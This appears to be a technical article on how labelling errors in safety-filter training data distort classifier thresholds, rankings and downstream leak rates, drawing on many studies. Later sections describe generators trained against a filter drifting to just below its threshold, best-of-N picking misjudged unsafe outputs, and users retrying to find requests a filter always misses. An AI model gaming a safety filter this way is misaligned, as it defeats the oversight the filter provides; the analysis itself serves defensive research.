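Raw agreement can be high even when labels are unreliable. Two annotators with these error rates, working independently, would agree on 95.9% of items, but their kappa would be only 0.27. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tweet labels. Raw agreement was above 97% for both scams and adult content, but kappa was lower for scams, which were rare and harder to label consistently.

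The same annotators' unsafe labels would be right much more often on a dataset like BeaverTails, in which 55% of labels are unsafe. If 55% of the items are truly unsafe, fewer than 2% of the annotators' unsafe labels would be wrong. A dataset's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many of its unsafe labels are wrong unless the share of unsafe items is also known.

### A second label or a new item?

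The obvious fix is to have a second annotator check the 288 items marked unsafe. An independent annotator with the same error rates would confirm about 81 of the 90 correct labels and only 4 of the 198 wrong ones. Keeping only the confirmed labels leaves 85, of which 95% are right, but loses nine items that really are unsafe. A third annotator could settle the 203 disagreements, which would recover about eight of the nine and let in another four wrong labels, for a total of 89 right and 8 wrong.

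Using the 288 labels on new random items instead would add about three correct unsafe labels and six wrong ones, so second labels are clearly the better use of them here.

The answer changes if the labelled items come from active learning. In OpenAI's experiment, about 40% of the selected items were unsafe. With the same error rates, annotators would mark 372 of 1,000 such items unsafe, and only 12 of those labels would be wrong. Second labels on all 372 would remove nearly all of the 12 errors. But 372 new items from the same source would add about 134 correct unsafe labels, so new items win easily. (Items near the policy boundary are harder to label, so the real error rates would probably be higher and the advantage smaller.)

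This fits the theoretical result for purely random errors. Second labels are the better choice when a particular label is likely to be wrong and a replacement would be hard to find. They are also more useful in a small test set, where each error distorts the measurement more.

Labelling everything several times is expensive. Zhu and colleagues estimate that labelling Civil Comments cost about two million dollars, based on ten annotators, seven categories and 1.5 cents per judgement.

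A second opinion also has to be independent to be useful. Suppose half of the 198 wrong labels come from unclear instructions that lead every annotator to mark prompts like "How do I kill a Python process?" as violent. A second annotator with the same instructions would confirm all 99 of these and about two of the others, so the confirmed labels would include 81 right ones and 101 wrong ones. In this case, clearer instructions would help more than additional annotators.

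Agreement with a label also depends on whether the second annotator sees it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested this on images labelled under specific policies. Annotators who saw the labels judged 95% of them reasonable, but people who answered without seeing them matched only 88% to 90%. Some of the disagreements may be over images with two defensible answers. In others, the reviewers may have accepted a wrong label because it was already there, or the people who hadn't seen it may have made mistakes.

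### Searching for suspicious labels

Second opinions correct more mistakes per new label if software first identifies the labels most likely to be wrong. Markov and colleagues regularly split OpenAI's training data in half, trained a filter on each half and used it to score the other half, because a filter can memorise wrong labels it was trained on. They flagged items where the prediction contradicted the label, and staff audited a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, people relabelled every flagged item. At exactly 30%, that takes about 3.3 new labels for each mistake corrected.

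The half-split check has a weakness when unsafe examples are scarce. A filter trained on very few of them may give every unsafe item a low score, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then flag correct unsafe labels as mistakes. Confident learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, adjusts for this in four steps:

1. Train classifiers on parts of the data and score each item with one that hasn't seen it.
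2. For each class, calculate the average probability that the classifiers assign to that class among the items labelled with it. This average becomes the cut-off for the class.
3. Flag an item if its probability for the other class reaches that class's cut-off (and, if both classes reach theirs, the other class is more likely).
4. Use the number of flagged items in each direction to estimate how often annotators mistake unsafe items for safe ones and the reverse.

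Suppose items labelled unsafe have an average unsafe score of 0.35, and items labelled safe have an average safe score of 0.97. Confident learning then flags an item labelled safe as possibly mislabelled if its unsafe score is at least 0.35. It flags an item labelled unsafe only if its safe score is at least 0.97, which means an unsafe score of 0.03 or lower. A cut-off of 0.5 would flag an item labelled unsafe with an unsafe score of 0.2, but confident learning does not.

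The software that Zhu and colleagues used finds likely label errors without training a classifier. A pretrained model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The method assumes that a text and its closest neighbours have the same true label. The software uses how often neighbours' labels differ to estimate how many safe texts are labelled unsafe and how many unsafe texts are labelled safe. It then flags about that many labels, choosing the ones that fit their neighbours worst.

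None of these methods can easily find a mistake that labellers make every time. If everyone marks a certain kind of threat as safe, the classifier learns to do the same, and neighbouring examples all have the same wrong label.

Human auditors can find such mistakes if they understand the policy better than the annotators do. In the example with 10,000 items, a random audit of 20 labels would find fewer than one error on average, but an audit of ten unsafe labels would find about seven. This is why Markov and colleagues stopped auditing at random. They calculated F1 for each category, taking the auditors' labels as correct, which showed where annotators needed retraining.

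### Automatic cleaning can remove the wrong labels

To test their software, Zhu and colleagues had people recheck 1,000 labels that it had flagged in Civil Comments and 1,000 that it hadn't. They found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the others, so the software had flagged 69% of the errors in the sample.

The software would catch a much smaller share of the wrong labels in the full dataset, because flagged labels were half of the sample but make up only about 5% of the dataset. Weighting the results to reflect this gives an overall error rate of about 20%, and the software finds roughly a tenth of those errors.

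Automatically changing the 1,000 flagged labels would have corrected 415 and made 585 correct labels wrong. But Zhu and colleagues separately checked about 200 comments and found that automatic cleaning raised label accuracy from 91% to 95%. The two checks imply error rates of 20% and 9% for the same dataset, so the checkers probably had different ideas of what counts as toxic. Flipping labels automatically helps only if more than half of the flags are right. Having people relabel the flagged items can be worthwhile even when far fewer flags are right, as with OpenAI's 30%.

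Mistaken changes are most harmful when they remove correct unsafe labels. The software changed 97 of the 1,000 labels from toxic to non-toxic, but 24 of those 97 comments were toxic. Zhu and colleagues also present a correction from another dataset that looks doubtful. The software changed "unsafe" to "safe" for an answer that attributes a link between vaccines and autism to mercury and formaldehyde, and then adds that no proven evidence supports a causal link.

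Correct labels on rare unsafe items are especially likely to be mistaken for errors. Suppose a dataset contains five messages that encourage self-harm in coded slang. Most of their neighbours are ordinary messages labelled safe, and a classifier trained on half the data sees only two or three examples of the slang. Both kinds of software would probably flag the five labels. Deleting those messages would leave the filter with no examples of this kind of harm, yet its measured accuracy might improve if the test data had been cleaned in the same way.

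When a model gets an item wrong, the item is often difficult but correctly labeled. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to misjudge. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used human checks to estimate that 36% to 41% of the collection's labels are wrong, so most are right.

Avinash and colleagues relabeled images more cautiously than text. They used the teacher's labels to change images from safe to unsafe, but kept every original unsafe label. As a result, at most 8% of the image labels changed, although the teacher's labels differed from the originals for 20% of the images. This rule protects rare examples of harm, but it also kept 2,104 images marked unsafe that the teacher classified as safe.

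## How does a wrong label become a wrong decision?

Some wrong labels pass every check, and the filter learns from them. If the errors follow a simple enough pattern, a one-line formula predicts their effect on the filter's scores.

### How noise moves the threshold

Take a request, and suppose that a share p of all requests like it are unsafe. A filter that had seen endless correct labels would give the request a score of p. But annotators mark unsafe items as safe at rate a, and safe items as unsafe at rate b. The request can then get the label "unsafe" in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the annotator notices, which has probability (1 − a)p, or it is safe and the annotator makes a mistake, which has probability b(1 − p). Adding these gives

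q = (1 − a − b)p + b

A filter trained on unlimited noisy labels would give the request a score of q instead of p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the formula for the general case, where a and b can differ from item to item.

As long as a + b is below 1, a higher p always means a higher q, so the noise doesn't change which of two requests scores higher. But it squeezes all the scores into the range from b to 1 − a, and a threshold chosen for the original scores is now in the wrong place. The true probability behind a noisy score is

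p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

If hurried annotators miss 30% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones, a threshold of 0.5 on the noisy scores corresponds to a true probability of 0.49 / 0.69, or about 0.71, that a request is unsafe. The filter therefore passes requests with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.71, which it should block. It also blocks fewer safe requests, so it would look like an improvement in a test that used only harmless traffic.

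When 5% of safe examples are labeled unsafe and 5% of unsafe examples are labeled safe, scores run from 0.05 to 0.95. An operator who wants to block anything with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe might set the threshold at 0.05, but the filter would then block practically everything, because even a cake recipe scores at least 0.05. The table shows where the threshold should go instead.

| Unsafe items marked safe (a) | Safe items marked unsafe (b) | To block above a true 5% | To block above a true 50% | To block above a true 90% |
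|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Symmetric noise, which flips safe and unsafe labels at the same rate, doesn't move a threshold of 0.5, so it is a mild test of a filter. Real errors are often mostly in one direction. For example, the teacher model that Avinash and colleagues used changed far more text labels from unsafe to safe than from safe to unsafe.

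Operators can avoid the shift by choosing the threshold based on its results. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter refused 0.1% of a collection of conversations. Since this kind of noise doesn't change the order of the scores, an ideal filter would refuse the same conversations whatever a and b were. Setting the threshold at the lowest score of any example labeled harmful also avoids the shift, but then a single harmless item mislabeled as harmful, with a score of 0.02, would lower the threshold to 0.02.

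Since a leads to misses and b to false blocks, the labels' overall accuracy is a poor guide to either. *GroundedGEO* (2026) measured the two effects separately in a generative search system that demotes sources making unsupported claims. When the labels identified only 20% of the unsupported sources instead of all of them, attack suppression fell from 0.223 to 0.017 on the paper's scale. When only 30% of the "unsupported" labels were correct, the system let few extra attacks through but demoted many legitimate sources.

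### When the errors depend on the item

Error rates usually vary between items. Menon and colleagues consider the case where both kinds of mistake are equally likely for any given item, with a probability f that stays below 50% but differs between items. A threshold of 0.5 still works, but any other threshold t has to move to t + f(1 − 2t), which depends on the item's f. To block everything above a true probability of 0.2, the operator would need a threshold of 0.21 for items that annotators get wrong 2% of the time and 0.44 for items they get wrong 40% of the time, but a filter has only one threshold.

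Wrong labels can also make a filter rank messages in the wrong order. Suppose a question about snake venom has a 5% chance of being unsafe, but annotators who don't know pharmacology mislabel such questions 40% of the time. A veiled threat has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and annotators mislabel messages like it 2% of the time. A filter trained on these labels scores the venom question 0.41 and the threat 0.31, so any threshold that blocks the threat also blocks the venom question.

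Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking stays correct if the error rates depend only on an item's place in the true order, are highest at p = 0.5 and fall off on both sides. (If a and b differ, a − b must also not increase as items become more likely to be unsafe.) These conditions fit annotators who understand the policy and hesitate over borderline cases, but they don't fit the venom question, which an expert would find easy.

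### Rare unsafe items

The formula assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, even purely random errors make the ranking worse, most of all among items that are unlikely to be unsafe.

If 2% of requests are unsafe in one group of 1,000 and 1% in another, correct labels will mark about 20 requests as unsafe in the first group and 10 in the second, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations. If 5% of safe requests are labeled unsafe and 5% of unsafe requests are labeled safe, the counts become about 68 and 59, a difference of only 0.8 standard deviations. Telling the groups apart as reliably as before then takes about five times as many labels. The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² from learning theory, where η is the error rate, is only 1.2 here because it leaves out the extra random variation that false alarms add when unsafe labels are rare.

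In *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wrong labels on 148,000 Wikipedia comments, 3% of them toxic. They flipped between 1% and 20% of the labels at random and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the filter's average precision as its threshold falls from flagging no comments to flagging all of them. A filter that scored comments at random would get about 0.03, because 3% of the comments are toxic.

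| Labels flipped | "Toxic" labels that are wrong | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 0.586 |
| 5% | 63% | 0.397 |
| 10% | 78% | 0.255 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.172 |

The network was very small, with one convolutional layer on top of pretrained word vectors, and every run used flipped labels. A modern guard model would probably be less affected by wrong labels.

### Ten unsafe examples

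With very few unsafe examples, the share with wrong labels depends heavily on luck. If a developer has ten examples and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance of two or more is 26%. Among 1,000 examples, about 100 labels would be wrong, and the number would almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. A developer can therefore plan for an error rate of about 10% with 1,000 examples, but not with ten, which may all be labeled correctly or include two errors.

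A single wrong label among the positives can also have a large effect. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their few positives as much total weight as all the negatives. With ten spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each "spam" label then counts as much as 175 "ordinary" labels. If one of the ten is really a staff notice about a canteen discount, it takes about 175 correctly labelled notices like it to cancel the error.

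The five classifiers that Yoon and colleagues combined protect against only one kind of labeling mistake. An unwanted image marked as acceptable misleads only the classifiers that happened to draw it, and because the method multiplies the scores, a low score from any other classifier still catches similar images. But all five learn from the same unwanted images, so an acceptable image marked as unwanted misleads all of them.

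*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) measured how few training labels must change to reverse a particular decision. Changing less than 2% of them was usually enough, sometimes even when the model had been confident. BERT, a small pretrained language model, took more changes than logistic regression. A deliberate search chose the most influential labels, and random errors would have much less effect. But annotators who all misread the same kind of request also mislabel a group of related examples.

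### Memorising the mistakes

Large networks can memorize wrong labels, though they usually learn the general pattern first. If annotators mark ten of 100 similar unsafe items as safe, the filter trains on 90 correct labels of 1 and ten wrong labels of 0. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, pulls each score toward its label with a force equal to the difference between them. When every score is 0.5, the correct labels pull up with a total force of 45, and the wrong ones pull down with a force of 5. The scores rise until the two forces balance at 0.9, which matches the formula's result for p = 1, a = 10% and b = 0.

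If training stops there, all 100 items have a high score. If it continues, the network can reduce its loss further only by giving the ten mislabelled items lower scores than the rest. Each mislabelled item has nine times as much effect on the training updates as a correctly labelled one. A large network can pick them out by an accidental detail, such as an unusual word, and new unsafe items that share the detail may then get low scores.

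*Planning to Learn* (2026) tracked a network learning to read handwritten digits with 30% of the labels wrong. The probability the network gave to the wrong labels dipped early on, then rose for the rest of training.

The usual remedy is early stopping. Developers hold back some labelled items and stop training when performance on them peaks. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found that this works even when the held-back labels are as noisy as the rest. Diochnos explains that when errors are random, a better model still agrees with the noisy labels more often. When Zhu and colleagues assigned wrong topics to 70% of a set of news articles, accuracy fell by only about 10%.

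That result would not carry over to a safety filter. Even with 70% of the labels wrong, the correct topic was still the most common label, at 30% against 23% for each of the three wrong topics. A filter has only two labels, so if 70% were wrong, most examples would have the opposite label. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipped labels in a task that also has two labels, classifying reviews as positive or negative.

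| Model | Accuracy with clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91% | 91% | 89% | 76% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94% | 91% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94% | 92% | 95% | 85% |

All three models did much worse at 40%, where learning theory says that 25 times as many labels are necessary. (Llama-2's improvement at 30% is probably chance.)

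Early stopping also did little against errors with a pattern. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained BERT on Hausa and Yorùbá news labelled by simple rules, such as filing any text that named an African country under "Africa". Half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on correct labels. When the errors were random, mislabelled articles still had noticeably higher losses than correctly labelled ones at the point where training stopped. The difference was much smaller with the rules' errors, so BERT had been learning right and wrong labels at similar speeds. Part of the damage may come from the small size of the Hausa and Yorùbá sets (2,045 and 1,340 articles, against 108,000 for the English news).

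### Flipping a guard model's labels

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports the largest test on an actual safety filter. Dongbin Na trained a guard model, LeanGuard, on 127,465 examples after flipping some of the labels at random. The table gives the average F1 over three tasks (recognising harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals), along with results for a smaller model, T5.

| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
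|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

LeanGuard lost only 2.5 points with almost a third of its labels wrong, but the conditions were favourable. It had plenty of examples and went through them only once, so it had little chance to memorise the errors. Safe and unsafe labels were flipped at the same rate, which kept the decision threshold at 0.5. Errors of 30% on unsafe items and 1% on safe ones would have moved it to 0.71, but Na didn't test uneven errors. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the "clean" labels contained some errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports errors in public test sets as well.

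F1 can also hide damage at the strict thresholds that operators use. Na compared LeanGuard with GuardReasoner-1B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, after training on the original labels. Their F1 scores differed by less than a point, but at a false-block rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. Na reports only F1 for the runs with flipped labels, so LeanGuard's recall at a strict threshold may have fallen by much more than 2.5 points or hardly at all.

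Suppose wrong labels lead a filter to give very high scores to one kind of harmless question, which makes up 1% of safe traffic. At a threshold of 0.5, the false-block rate might rise from 5% to 6%, and F1 would barely change. But if an operator tolerates only 1% false blocks, these questions alone reach that limit. The operator must either set the threshold high enough to block no other safe traffic, or raise it further, above these questions' scores. Either way, the filter misses unsafe items it used to catch.

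Averages can also hide errors that affect a single topic. *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022) trained simple word-based filters for 30 servers of a social network. Flipping 25% of the labels at random lowered the average F1 by 11.9%. Marking every post on a server's main topic as non-toxic lowered it by 4.7%, because the labels remained consistent. A filter that learned those labels perfectly would let through all the toxic posts on that topic.

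### Fewer examples, more damage

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, ran a similar test with much less data, using a full training set of 2,818 examples. Their model, Laya, reads a message and picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a complaint. It is not a safety filter, but it uses the same pretrained network as LeanGuard, ModernBERT-large. In some runs they replaced labels with a random wrong answer, and in one run they used the answer that Laya most often confused with the right one.

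| Wrong labels | Training examples | Change in accuracy | Correct examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 2,818 | −0.2 points | not estimated |
| 20%, random | 2,818 | −3.4 points | about 1,100 |
| 20%, random | 1,413 | −5.6 points | about 480 |
| 20%, most confusable | 2,818 | −7.4 points | about 460 |
| 40%, random | 2,818 | −8.7 points | not estimated |

The same share of errors did more harm in the smaller training set. Confusable errors did more than twice as much harm as random ones, and made a set of 2,818 examples about as useful as 460 correctly labeled ones. *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?* (2023) found the same pattern in image classifiers when half the labels were wrong.

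Part of that difference comes from having many possible answers. Random errors are spread over all the wrong answers, while confusable errors all go to one. A safety filter has only one wrong answer, so its random errors all go to one too. Khan and Misri didn't test errors that always go to the same, randomly chosen wrong answer, which would have shown how much the confusion itself matters.

Laya's scores also shrank, as the formula predicts. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below, and with 40%, 24.3 points below. The training software also adjusted the confidence on noisy labels, which probably added to the effect. An operator who retrains a filter on noisier labels but keeps the old threshold can therefore miss more unsafe items, even if the filter ranks items as well as before. With 20% symmetric noise,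 an ideal filter's scores never exceed 0.8, so a threshold of 0.85 would block nothing.

Each noise level in the table had only one run, and the loss at 10% could be as large as 1.7 points. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, including those in the test set, so the experiment didn't directly test the effect of human mistakes. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. Khan and Misri estimate that errors at that rate in training would lower the score by 0.1 points if random and 1.3 points if confusable.

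Experiments that put wrong labels into a safety filter with only tens of unsafe examples are hard to find. The hallucination detectors of Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues are a rough substitute, since their whole dataset has 3,224 answers. With 15% wrong labels, the F1 of a fine-tuned detector fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and random errors lowered it as much as item-dependent ones. The two kinds of error differed only in their reported effect on accuracy, which stayed at about 73% with random errors but fell to between 68% and 70% with item-dependent ones. The performance of a detector that was instead given three labelled examples in its prompt barely changed, probably because it relied mostly on the model's earlier training.

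### Correcting for known error rates

Developers who know a and b can use them in training through a method called loss correction. The network estimates p, the training software converts it to q with the formula, and the loss compares q with the noisy label. After training, the filter outputs p.

Suppose a = 30% and b = 1%, and annotators marked an item safe but the network assigns it a 99% probability of being unsafe. Ordinary cross-entropy gives this a penalty of −ln(0.01), or 4.6. After correction, q is 0.69 and the penalty is only 1.2, because annotators often miss unsafe items. An "unsafe" label on an item with a 99% predicted probability of being safe still gets a penalty of 4.1, because annotators rarely make that mistake.

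The correction depends on accurate estimates. If a is really 30% but the developer assumes 10%, a threshold meant to be 0.5 ends up at a true probability of 0.64, and the filter is too lenient. If the developer assumes 50%, it ends up at 0.36, and the filter is too strict. Measuring a is hard because the unsafe items that annotators missed are scattered among many safe ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels, an expert would have to recheck about 970 "safe" labels to find each missed item.

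Developers can avoid estimating a and b by training for AUROC instead of accuracy. If a share u of the items marked unsafe and a share v of the items marked safe are really unsafe, a filter with a true AUROC of A has an AUROC of

1/2 + (u − v)(A − 1/2)

on the noisy labels. The filter that ranks best on noisy labels is therefore also the one that ranks best on clean ones. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) builds on this result, which also holds for the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate. Minimising the plain error rate, by contrast, requires u, v and the base rate, according to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021). The operator still needs some clean labels to choose a threshold, and the guarantee fails if the error rates vary between items in the way they did for the venom question.

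Menon and colleagues also tested an algorithm called Isotron, which doesn't require knowing the error rates but assumes that errors are most common at the boundary between classes. On a task with two handwritten digits, it reached 88% accuracy when 39% of labels were wrong, compared with 83% for ordinary regression. When 16% were wrong, it was no more accurate than regression.

### Losses that tolerate errors

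Cross-entropy puts no limit on the penalty for a single item, which is why mislabelled items come to dominate training. A robust loss limits it. With absolute error, for example, a score of s costs 1 − s if the label is "unsafe" and s if it is "safe". The two costs always add up to 1. If L is the cost under the correct label, the average cost under symmetric noise at rate η is

(1 − η)L + η(1 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + η

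This is smallest exactly when L is smallest, so the best filter stays the same and nobody has to know η. But this holds only if the error rates are equal in both directions. With a = 30% and b = 1%, absolute error still puts the boundary at a true probability of 0.71. It also pushes every score towards 0 or 1, which leaves the operator few intermediate scores to use when setting a strict threshold.

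Generalised cross-entropy is a compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. When Na trained LeanGuard with it on the original labels, F1 was 81.8, about a point lower than with ordinary cross-entropy. Na didn't try it on flipped labels, where it might have helped.

The choice of loss can also matter for probes. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that, for a large family of common losses, symmetric noise in some datasets makes a trained linear classifier no better than random guessing. These datasets are artificial, but they show that a simple model isn't automatically safe from noise.

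Other methods ignore the examples that fit worst. Chen, Chern and colleagues repeatedly gave zero weight to comments whose loss was far above the lowest. On the toxic comments, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.586 to 0.671 with 1% of labels flipped, but only from 0.255 to 0.282 with 10%. *Planning to Learn* uses a loss that ignores examples the network is unlikely to learn in the remaining training time, and it beat cross-entropy at every noise level on the handwritten digits. Both methods treat a poor fit as a sign of a wrong label, so they can discard correctly labelled examples of rare harms, as automatic cleaning can.

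These methods may add little to a pretrained model with early stopping. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues tried four, and gave two of them the true error rates, which developers wouldn't normally have. The best method beat plain BERT by less than 4 points when the errors were random, and by less than 1.5 points when they came from the keyword rules. No method was consistently the best, and some did worse than plain BERT.

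Ensembles average out labeling errors only if their members learn from different labels. If a developer splits 5,000 unsafe examples among five classifiers, a random wrong label affects only one of them, and the other four can outvote it. With ten unsafe examples, each classifier would get only two, so in practice they have to train on the same examples, including any mislabeled ones. Even with many examples, splitting them doesn't help if annotators made the same mistake throughout.

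Keeping every annotator's label, instead of only the majority label, preserves some information about which texts are doubtful. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) trains a filter this way. The method assumes that the developer has a small set of correctly labelled examples and that each text has at least one correct label. The second assumption fails when unclear instructions lead every annotator to make the same mistake.

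## What do a filter's errors do further down the line?

Users only receive what a filter delivers, and how much of that is unsafe depends on the generator as well as the filter. Let π be the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate. Of all outputs, a share πm is unsafe and gets through, and a share (1 − π)(1 − f) is safe and gets through. The unsafe share of delivered outputs is therefore

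πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

When 0.1% of a generator's outputs are unsafe, a filter that misses 5% of unsafe outputs and blocks 1% of safe ones lets through about one unsafe output per 20,000 delivered, or 0.005%. If a new generator raises the base rate to 1%, the unsafe share of delivered outputs rises to 0.05%, and at a base rate of 10% it reaches 0.56%. While unsafe outputs are rare, this share grows roughly in proportion to the base rate.

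False blocks also raise this share, because they remove safe outputs from the total. If the filter blocked 50% of safe outputs instead of 1%, the unsafe share would roughly double even though no more unsafe outputs got through. Operators therefore need to look at the number of leaks as well as the share.

Measured rates give a sense of scale. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained several versions of an image generator. About 1% of their images were unsafe with ordinary prompts. With a test set of mostly adversarial prompts, the figure was between 16.6% and 26.4%, depending on the training data. For the filter, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier for sexual images that had a miss rate of 11.9% and a false-block rate of 10.4% on one internal test. The formula gives these results for the combination:

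| Prompts and generator | Unsafe before the filter | Unsafe after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1% | 0.13% |
| Mostly adversarial, safest training data | 16.6% | 2.6% |
| Mostly adversarial, least safe training data | 26.4% | 4.5% |

Nobody ran this filter on these images, which also included violence and other harms. The formula assumes that the miss rate stays the same when the generator changes, but a new generator may produce kinds of unsafe image that the filter never learned to recognise. Friedrich and colleagues also gave their prompts to 17 open image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that newer models tended to produce a larger share of unsafe images, with the share rising by about six percentage points per year.

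### A hundred attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of delivering something unsafe. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

The result is very different if the 0.5% is an average over requests with different risks. The table shows the share of requests that leak at least once.

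| How the risk is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request leaks 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| One request in 10 leaks 5% of the time | 0.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| One request in 200 always leaks | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Testing each request once can't distinguish these cases. Limiting the number of attempts helps in the first case but does nothing in the last, where the filter consistently misses the same requests. Anyone who finds such a request can use it every time and share it with others. A user who tries 100 different requests still has a 39% chance of finding one.

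Real generators fall in between. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of their test prompts and generated 16 images from each, without a filter. Of all the images, 15.6% were unsafe, but 57% of the prompts never produced an unsafe image, 40% sometimes did and 2% always did. If every prompt had carried the same 15.6% risk, only about 7% would have produced no unsafe images.

Filters tend to be more consistent than generators, since most give an identical text or image the same score every time. With such a filter, retrying works only because the generator produces something different. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences by treating each request's chance of success as unknown, instead of applying one average to all requests. Estimating these chances takes repeated tests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps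 in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), estimated failure rates were close to zero after a few runs of each prompt and levelled off only after more runs.

### Picking the best of many candidates

Operators can also make many attempts themselves. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N candidates, and the system delivers the one with the best score. This is usually cautious when N is small, but when N is large, the winning candidate may have the best score only because the filter misjudged it.

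Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are unsafe, and a filter gives each output a safety score. The scores of safe outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The scores of unsafe outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

| Safety score | Share of all outputs | Unsafe share among them |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 10% |
| Above 2 | 47% | 3.4% |
| Above 4 | 2.3% | 10% |
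| Above 5 | 0.18% | 34% |
| Above 6 | 0.016% | 83% |

Choosing the highest-scoring of a handful of candidates makes the result safer. But the highest-scoring of 10,000 will probably score above 6, and most outputs that score that high are unsafe ones that the filter badly misjudged. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When scores are normally distributed, extra candidates can make the result worse if the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

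*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can only return something the generator already produces. A rare mistake is therefore unlikely to appear without many draws. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe but gets the top score, such an output has a 9.5% chance of appearing among 100 candidates and a 63% chance among 1,000.

One remedy is to pick a candidate at random, giving those with better scores better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time, and found a modest benefit. The steering Yoon and colleagues used may have a similar weakness, because it pushes each image towards whatever the classifier scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

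### Training a generator against a filter

Training can have a larger effect than selection because it changes what the generator produces. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a generator to avoid blocks moves its outputs to just below the filter's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering an answer's score from 0.6 to 0.45 earns the reward, whether the answer is safer or only looks safer. Filters are least reliable near the threshold, so both misses and false blocks should become more common.

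Ball and Haupt instead rewarded answers for being useful and for having a filter score far from the threshold of 0.5. A clearly harmful answer with a score of 0.98 gets the same distance reward as a harmless one at 0.02, because the filter will reliably block it. They trained four generators this way and had GPT-4.1 rate what the whole system delivered. Harmfulness fell in all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B, and helpfulness didn't fall significantly in any. The main comparison was with the generators before this training, so it shows that avoiding the threshold helps but doesn't measure how much damage the usual training does.

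Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured what happens to a filter's blind spot during training. Jev is a commercial filter that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before any training, it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Lee and colleagues then trained two language models with Jev's output as the reward and used Qwen3Guard to count harmful answers.

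They tracked both the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed and its share of all remaining harm, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and Jev confidently passes ten of them. Training then removes four of those ten and 80 of the other 90, leaving 16 harmful answers. The number that Jev confidently passes falls from ten to six, but their share of the remaining harm rises from 10% to 38%.

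The amount of hidden harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, although its share rose in most of them. The amount rose in both runs that used a yes-or-no reward, which gave full marks to any answer with less than a 50% probability of harm. This may be because such a reward gives a model no incentive to make a barely acceptable answer clearly safe. These counts depend on Qwen3Guard, which may miss some of the same answers as Jev.

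Training against an imperfect filter can still make a model much safer overall. When the reward also included helpfulness on ordinary prompts, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

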